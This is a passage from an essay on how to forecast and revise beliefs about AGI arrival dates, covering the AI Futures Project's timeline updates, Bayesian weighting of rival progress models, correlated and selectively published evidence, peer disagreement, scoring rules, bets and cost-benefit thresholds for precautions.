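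The delays should still reduce the forecaster's confidence in the 6.7% annual rate. At that rate, the chance of going 30 years without AGI is only one in eight, while at 1% a year it is 74%. Someone who began with even odds between these two rates should, after 30 years without AGI, be about 86% sure of the lower one and forecast a much later date, rather than repeating "ten years" every decade with the same confidence.

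### The AI Futures Project before November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a good case for these tests because it has published its revisions in detail. When it released *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. By November 2025 he had moved it to around 2030, as events unfolded more slowly than the scenario had predicted. From the start of 2026, the group moved its dates earlier. The table gives medians for the automated coder, the first milestone in the group's model.

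| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The group clearly passes the test of revising in both directions. The April update is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The group also does well at stating in advance what would count against its forecast. *AI 2027* gave figures for almost every month, and two of its authors graded them in public. The group would have done better still if it had stated the score at which it would give up on early dates, because a scenario with dozens of figures can fail gradually.

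The group's record on definitions is more mixed. *AI 2027* used the term "superhuman coder", the later model used "automated coder", and by November the headline milestone was a superhuman AI researcher. Anyone who compared only the headlines could easily draw the wrong conclusion. But the group defined each term, and it used one fixed milestone, TED-AI, for its own long-run comparison. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that their TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier in the April update, so a change of definition does not explain that shift.

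They gave several reasons for the shift, and these don't all have the same standing. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to four, after new measurements. He also lowered the required horizon from three working years to one, which brings the date about six months closer. If we start from a horizon of one hour and assume steady doubling, the shorter doubling time has a bigger effect:

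*log₂(6,000) × (5.5 − 4) = 19 months earlier*

In this simple version, about three-quarters of the change comes from the data, and the rest comes from moving the finishing line closer after seeing an impressive result. The group's model is more complicated, and the actual shift was smaller than the two effects combined.

By Lakatos's standard, the shorter doubling time was progressive. It predicted faster growth than the old estimate, and in November The Information reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, although METR had changed its tasks by then. The lower threshold hasn't yet been tested in this way. It predicts that a company whose models reach a horizon of one working year will no longer need human programmers. If a company's models reach that horizon and it still needs human programmers, Kokotajlo should give up the lower threshold. Moving to another measure without saying so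 would be a bad sign.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention that some researchers they respect at AI companies still expect automated AI research sooner than the group does, and are "doubling down" on it. They give this little weight, but argue that it must count for something, because if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt the date. The logic is correct, but the evidence is very weak. Committed people would double down whether or not they were right, and large companies would almost certainly employ a few of them either way. If the chance of finding such people is 99% when they are right and 90% when they are wrong, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1.

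### Definitions that move

Believers can count a prediction as correct by loosening its terms. After Dario Amodei's deadline for AI to be writing 90% of code passed, he defended the forecast by saying it was true within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Some people had understood him that way from the start, but the original prediction stated no such limit. Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 model AGI in spring 2025, and Greg Brockman said the same of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If either is right, AGI can exist without transforming society, so a believer who counts its arrival as a successful prediction can't also count it as the arrival of transformative AI.

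Sceptics can do the opposite and demand a harder test after each success. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 a computer that could only play chess beat the world champion. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence had good reason to, because they had learned that chess doesn't require general intelligence. Changing tests is reasonable if a person can explain what the old test missed and name a new one before AI passes it. But if a sceptic rejects each test only after a machine passes it, and never offers another, no result could change their mind.

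One sceptic who did better wrote online in October 2025 that AGI had well under a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years. When others cited language models' work in mathematics, the sceptic replied that the models were only searching for papers, but agreed that a model which could read the literature and produce new proofs on request would have had a novel idea. Eleven months later OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The proof removes one of the reasons for the forecast, that language models cannot come up with anything new, so the sceptic's estimate should rise. It doesn't refute the forecast, because the sceptic never said that such a proof would amount to AGI.

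Gary Marcus took a bigger risk when he called Eric Schmidt's prediction about mathematics "pure fantasy". The phrase doesn't correspond to an exact probability, but it can hardly mean more than 2%. If a believer had given the same prediction 50%, its success favours the believer by a factor of at least 25 on that question. How much Marcus should change his view on AGI depends on whether he thinks progress in mathematics will carry over to other work.

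A sceptic could answer that mathematics is a special case because a program can check the result. This would be a degenerating move if it served only to explain away the proofs. But it also predicts that AI will stay weak at work that a program can't check, and METR's November results fit that prediction, since its staff found no useful evaluations among those that models designed. The prediction could fail within a year or two. If models begin to design evaluations that METR's own researchers want to use, the sceptic will have to give up the exception or explain in advance which kind of work it still covers.

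## How to revise a belief, and act on it, without proof

A forecaster can be open to evidence and still not know how much a new result should change their forecast. One answer is to write down a few rival models of AI progress, give each a weight, and state what each predicts for a measurement on a particular date. Once the measurement is made, the forecaster can use Bayes's rule to update the weights and then calculate a new timeline from them.

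### One forecaster, three models

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster called Nadia considers three models. In the first, time horizons keep doubling about every four months. In the second, progress slows. In the third, AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating. She gives each model a weight and works out when AGI would arrive if that model were right.

| Model | Weight | AGI by end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
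|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 50% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Slowdown | 30% | 2% | 10% | 35% |
| Self-accelerating progress | 20% | 60% | 90% | 97% |

Her own timeline is the weighted average. For 2035 it is:

*0.5 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 41%*

She then picks two things to watch. One is how much the longest time horizon grows during 2027. The other is whether, by spring 2028, METR's staff find most of the evaluations that AI designs for them useful. In November 2026 they found none useful. She writes down what each model predicts before she sees either result.

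| Possible result | Steady trend | Slowdown | Self-accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon grows less than 4-fold in 2027 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Horizon grows 4- to 12-fold | 60% | 25% | 40% |
| Horizon grows more than 12-fold | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Most AI-designed evaluations are useful by spring 2028 | 30% | 10% | 70% |

The horizon grows ninefold, so Nadia multiplies each model's weight by the probability of 4- to 12-fold growth under that model, which gives 0.30, 0.075 and 0.08. Dividing each by their total, 0.455, gives new weights of 66%, 16% and 18%. In spring 2028 METR still finds few of the evaluations useful. The probability of that outcome was 70%, 90% and 30% under the three models, so she multiplies the new weights by these figures and again divides each result by the total.

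| | December 2026 | After ninefold growth | After the poor evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on steady trend | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| Weight on slowdown | 30% | 16% | 22% |
| Weight on self-accelerating progress | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| AGI by end of 2030 | 18% | 17% | 12% |
| AGI by end of 2035 | 41% | 44% | 37% |
| AGI by end of 2045 | 70% | 76% | 71% |

Ninefold growth in a year sounds like good news for anyone who expects AGI soon, yet Nadia's figure for 2030 slips by a point. The result counted against a slowdown, but it also counted slightly against acceleration, and most of her probability for 2030 came from acceleration. A single number for "progress" would have hidden this. (The calculation leaves out the fact that AGI has not arrived by spring 2028, which is weak evidence too and might take off another point.)

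A forecaster can go wrong by relying on a measurement for which rival models predict the same result. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, three of the people behind *AI 2027* write jointly with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Some of them spent two days at a July 2025 workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both sides thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. If both views predict such results, even an impressive new benchmark record has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between them.

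The true model may also be missing from the list. Nadia's three models together gave the ninefold result a 45.5% chance, so it was not surprising. If all three had given it 3%, she could still have calculated new weights in the same way, but she should have suspected that none of the models was right. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up put the AI Futures Project in that position in November 2026.

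Few people publish a plan for revising their beliefs, but *Some of my predictable updates on AI* is a rough example. It lists the writer's predictions for the following year or so and how the writer should change their mind if those predictions fail. The writer calls the predictions speculative and imprecise, and wrote the list partly to force themselves to make some.

### Expecting to change your mind

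Before the second result came in, Nadia could work out how each outcome would change her forecast for 2035. Useful evaluations would raise it from 44% to 57%, and poor ones would lower it to 37%. She gave useful evaluations a 34% chance and poor ones 66%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by those chances, is 44%, the same as her current forecast.

This is the Reflection rule again. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives its usual names in mathematics, the law of total expectation or of iterated expectations. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and thinks it 80% likely that METR's next report will raise this to 35%. If the report disappoints, they must fall to *x*, where:

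*0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × x = 30%, so x = 10%*

Many people would raise their estimate by 5 points after a good report but explain away a bad one. If they start at 30% and think a good report is 80% likely, their estimate after the report will average 34%, so they should be at 34% already.

The direction of a change in belief can be predictable even though the average change can't. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but there is a 1% chance that their confidence will drop to zero. A believer who expects each new model to confirm a trend is in the same position. Each confirmation should raise their confidence a little, and a clear failure should lower it a lot.

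The rule also applies to sceptics who say they will take AGI seriously once they see some particular achievement. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by 2035 a 2% chance, but would raise that to 20% if an AI system ran a firm's accounts for months, and thinks there is an even chance of this happening by 2030. Half of 20% is 10%, so the sceptic's forecast should be at least 10% now. More generally, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will ever rise *x*-fold.

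Carlsmith found an error of this sort in his own work on AI catastrophe, rather than arrival dates. He had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the necessary kind of AI by then at 65%, which implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did build it. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more worried than that, so he decided the 5% was too low. He also noticed that new language models surprised him at a gut level even though he had predicted rapid improvement. A demonstration can feel like new evidence because it is vivid, but someone who had already predicted it should hardly change their estimate.

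A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds a useful check on people who move too much. A forecaster at 20% can have at most a 2/3 chance of later reaching 30%, and one at 30% at most a 7/8 chance of later falling to 20%. The chance of ten complete swings up and down is therefore at most:

*(2/3 × 7/8)^10 = 0.5%*

Someone whose forecast has gone back and forth like this with every product launch has probably been overreacting to each one.

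### Several signs with one cause

Nadia treated her two results as independent given a model. Forecasters' evidence is usually less tidy. Suppose a benchmark record, a jump in revenue and enthusiastic reports from staff could all result from the release of one strong new AI model. The release has a 60% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Each of the three signs has a 90% chance of appearing if there was a release and a 20% chance if there wasn't.

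Each sign alone is about 1.5 times as likely if progress is fast as if it is not. A careless forecaster multiplies the ratios for three signs, gets about 3.5, and raises the probability of fast progress from 30% to 60%. But once the first sign has made a strong release likely, the other two add much less information.

| Sign, in the order it arrives | Likelihood ratio, given the signs before it | Probability of fast progress afterwards |
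|---|---|---|
| Benchmark record | 1.51 | 39% |
| Jump in revenue | 1.22 | 44% |
| Enthusiastic staff | 1.06 | 46% |

A hundred more signs of this kind could not raise the combined ratio above 2, because the release is only twice as probable if progress is fast. Nobody knows these figures exactly, but a forecaster can still ask how surprising a new sign would be to someone who already knows about the others.

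The same caution applies to forecasts. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift to earlier dates as a robust signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power, which they call independent methods. But they also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated, and this weakens their case that the signal is robust. People who trade on prediction markets also read the surveys and the models, so the agreement is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between three separate investigations would be.

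### Sources with something to gain

AI companies produce much of the evidence about AI, and they choose what to publish. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of a striking result if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. A striking result on one test that an outsider picked has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the company ran ten such tests and announced only its best result, the chance of something striking is 97% if progress is fast and 65% if it is slow:

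*(1 − 0.7^10) / (1 − 0.9^10) = 1.5*

The company need not have lied about anything. The announcement is simply less informative, because there would probably have been one either way.

Sarma and colleagues describe two episodes that show why it matters how a test result was produced. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a Llama 4 model in a public ranking but released a substantially different one. When a developer has paid for a test or tuned a model for it, the score deserves a likelihood ratio closer to 1 until an outsider repeats the result. Neither episode shows that the companies' models were weak.

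Secrecy is harder to interpret. A missing figure suggests a bad result if a company hides only its bad figures, but it isn't evidence either way if the company hides anything that might help a competitor, since that would remove good and bad details alike. Anthropic gave the second reason for its deletions from METR's report. A reader who half believes this explanation should treat the deletions as weak evidence of whatever they think Anthropic wanted to hide. Readers shouldn't assume that the deleted material supports what they already believed.

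### How far to defer to people who disagree

Nadia is now at 37% for 2035, and a colleague who has seen the same evidence is at 10%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have only studied this situation closely since the start of this century. Those who hold conciliatory views think she should move her estimate towards that of an equally capable colleague, while those who hold steadfast views think she may sometimes keep her own.

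*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the best-known conciliatory position, the equal weight view, with the example of a horse race. You and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a close finish and name different winners. If you were 70% confident that you were right just because the judgement was yours, then after 100 such disagreements you would conclude that you had been right in about 70 of them, and so that you were the better judge, without ever checking who won a race. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that you should be only 50% confident.

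He does not say that people should always split the difference. If two friends divide a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each and the other $280, the first can reasonably be confident that the second has made a mistake. How far you should move towards the other person's view depends on how likely you would have thought it, before working through the question, that you would be right in a disagreement of that sort.

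Kelly (2011) argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view is false. Under that view, if one person gives a claim 50% and an equally able person gives it 10%, both should move to 30%. Kelly objects that the evidence may allow a range of reasonable answers. If one person holds 70% and another a slightly lower figure, and both know that both figures are reasonable, it is hard to see why they should have to change them when they meet. A defender of equal weight has to reply that every body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, which few philosophers who work with probabilities accept. Kelly holds that what people should believe depends on their total evidence.

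Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that the equal weight view also gives its supporters a reason to be less confident in it, since many able philosophers reject it. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, finds that the result can depend on whether a person defers before or after taking in other evidence. This happens with simple averaging. If two people give a claim probabilities of 60% and 10%, and then learn something that favours it with a likelihood ratio of 3, averaging first takes them to 35% and then to 62%. Updating first takes them to 82% and 25%, which average to 53%. Multiplying their odds and taking the square root avoids the problem, giving 55% in either order.

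Kelly's objection seems right for small disagreements about AGI. Davidson's range of reasonable starting points spans a factor of ten, so the evidence can hardly justify choosing 25% over 30%. The objection is less convincing when one person says 10% and another says 60%, because at least one of them has probably made a mistake that the other can help find.

Elga argues that people with such a gap seldom move because, in a real dispute, each person's reasoning depends on their views about many other things, so they don't regard the other as an equal. A believer and a sceptic may also disagree about benchmarks, economics and the honesty of companies. This describes the AI debate well, but anyone could use it as an excuse to ignore all their critics. Scored forecasts help Nadia avoid this, because she can compare her record with her colleague's without first deciding which of them is right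 about AGI. If he has been as accurate as she has on AI, she should move a good part of the way towards him, but less if he has been accurate only about elections. If either can point to a specific error, such as counting three signs separately when they had one cause, they should correct it before averaging their estimates.

### What scores and bets can and can't reveal

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. It is strictly proper, in the definition that *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) uses, if forecasters can expect the best score only by reporting what they really believe. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the error. Someone who believes 30% and reports *q* expects a penalty of:

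*0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q²*

That is 0.21 for an honest report of 30%, and 0.25 for either 10% or 50%, so neither exaggeration nor false modesty pays.

The choice of scoring rule matters for people who give very low probabilities. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) notes that this score has no lower limit, while the squared penalty is bounded. If AGI arrives, a sceptic who said 2% gets a squared penalty of 0.96 and one who said 0.002% gets 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are −3.9 and −10.8. The logarithmic rule therefore gives sceptics a reason to think about whether AGI is unlikely or almost impossible.

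No rule can score a forecast for 2050 before 2050. The question may also become void, because nobody agrees on whether AGI has arrived or because the organisation that asked has disappeared. This can distort even honest incentives. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance, but expects that if it does arrive, there is an even chance that nobody will ever settle the question. A score will then exist in only half of the worlds with AGI and in all the worlds without it, so the report that earns the best score is:

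*0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70) = 18%*

One alternative is to score people against other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, an organiser randomly divides forecasters into groups and rewards each group for coming close to another's forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a test with 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks. Those under reciprocal scoring were more accurate than people who had no such incentive, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than people scored on the real outcomes. They also spent as much time and looked up as many sources. The review notes, however, that the test's set-up was not quite reciprocal scoring. The method is promising for questions without an answer, but because it rewards agreement, it does not penalise an error that everyone shares.

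Bets have a different weakness. Suppose a believer gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance but thinks money will be worth a tenth as much to them afterwards. A bet of £1,000 at even odds then looks terrible:

*0.6 × £100 − 0.4 × £1,000 = −£340*

The believer would have to win almost £6,700 for the bet to be worth taking. A sceptic would be wrong to treat a refusal as proof that the believer is insincere. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay the believer up front, and for the believer to repay a larger sum later if transformative AI has not arrived.

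In 2024 Vasco Grilo made such a bet with Greg Colbourn about human extinction, a much more extreme claim than the arrival of AGI. Grilo put up €10,000, and was to get twice that in early 2028 if AI had not killed everyone. If he could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the bet was worth making only if he expected to get at least 60% of the repayment. For Colbourn, it was like borrowing at about 21% a year for three years and eight months. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, someone objected that a believer who locks up the repayment as a guarantee gains nothing, and would do better to spend that money now. Someone else asked about cheaper loans, and was told that only loans secured on cryptocurrency were available, at about 10%.

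An ordinary loan wouldn't be repaid after human extinction either, so borrowing at 10% would have been cheaper than the bet, whatever probability the borrower gave to extinction. The bet's main attraction was that it provided money without collateral, so its terms reflect credit and trust as much as beliefs. Bets are more informative when they concern something that will happen while money still works normally, such as next year's time horizons.

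### Acting before anyone knows

A decision doesn't need a settled date. Preparation is worthwhile when:

*probability of the event × loss that the preparation would avoid > cost of the preparation*

A precaution is worth its cost if the probability of the event is higher than that cost divided by the loss the precaution would prevent. In the example below, the event is the arrival of transformative AI by 2035, and the sums are invented.

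| Preparation | Cost | Avoidable loss | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government team that tests new AI systems | £0.1 billion | £5 billion | 2% |
| A benefits system that can cope with sudden mass unemployment | £1 billion | £20 billion | 5% |
| Closing training courses for jobs that AI may take over | £4 billion | £10 billion | 40% |

A person at 10% and a person at 60% should both support the first two and disagree about the third. They can argue about dates without changing the decision on the testing team, so it would be more useful to argue about whether the team would work. If it would prevent the loss only a quarter of the time, the avoidable loss drops to £1.25 billion and the threshold rises to 8%, just below the first person's 10%.

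The two camps in Asterisk reached an agreement of this kind. In late 2025 the three from *AI 2027* had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. All five supported independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Their list does not include a halt to AI development, which would require far greater sacrifices and so a higher probability to justify it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI catastrophe, one sceptic likewise told Rosenberg and colleagues that 1% and 25% were both "too damn high", so the policy should be the same for either.

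People who agree on a forecast may still disagree on policy, because they value the losses differently. Sarma and colleagues also observe that officials can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether any particular action would change the outcome. They suggest asking for conditional forecasts, such as how the date would change under different levels of investment.

When delay does no harm, people should usually wait for more evidence before acting. A government can wait for signs of displacement before helping displaced workers, but it needs years to pass the laws and build the systems to deliver that help, so it has to start that work early. Sarma and colleagues propose signs that should make planners reconsider, including AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both signs could appear soon, since the best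 models can already finish week-long tasks and, by Anthropic's estimate, lead about a quarter of its research. But Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic responses, since AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable and policy hardly changed.

Some people plan for early dates because they think they could have more influence if AGI came soon. That can be a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive. Someone who prepares for AGI in 2029 should still be able to say that they give that date only a 10% chance.

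### Do tiny probabilities then decide everything?

Under the formula, a one in a million chance of losing £1,000 trillion justifies spending £1 billion. Anyone who claims the loss would be a thousand times larger can then demand £1 trillion. Sarma and colleagues concede that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any level of precaution.

One reply is that precautions can do harm. A badly designed rule may protect large companies from smaller competitors, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research whose loss nobody will notice. If a one in a million chance of disaster counts, so does a one in a million chance that the rule prevents a discovery of similar value. When both probabilities are guesses, the formula can't determine which is larger. Money spent on precautions also has other uses, including protection against dangers whose probability is better known.

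Another part is that nobody can estimate probabilities this small. No evidence about AI distinguishes one in a million from one in a hundred million, yet the first justifies spending £1 billion here and the second only £10 million. It seems reasonable to give little weight to a calculation whose answer depends on that difference. Some people would go further and ignore every probability below a fixed limit, say 1 in 10,000. This rule is arbitrary and easy to abuse. Anyone could divide a 1% danger into 200 separate dangers of 1 in 20,000 and ignore them all, so the limit would have to apply to the total. No version of the rule is wholly satisfactory, but rejecting all of them means accepting some very strange conclusions about extreme cases.

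The dispute over transformative AI is mostly not an extreme case, because the LEAP experts' forecast for AGI, and even Davidson's much lower prior, are well above the 2% needed to justify the testing team. The objection is strong against an expensive policy that depends on AGI arriving next year, or on a loss that nobody can put a limit on. A sceptic who gives AGI by 2036 one chance in 10,000 should support a precaution only if it would avoid a loss at least 10,000 times its cost, and can fairly ask its supporters for evidence that it would.
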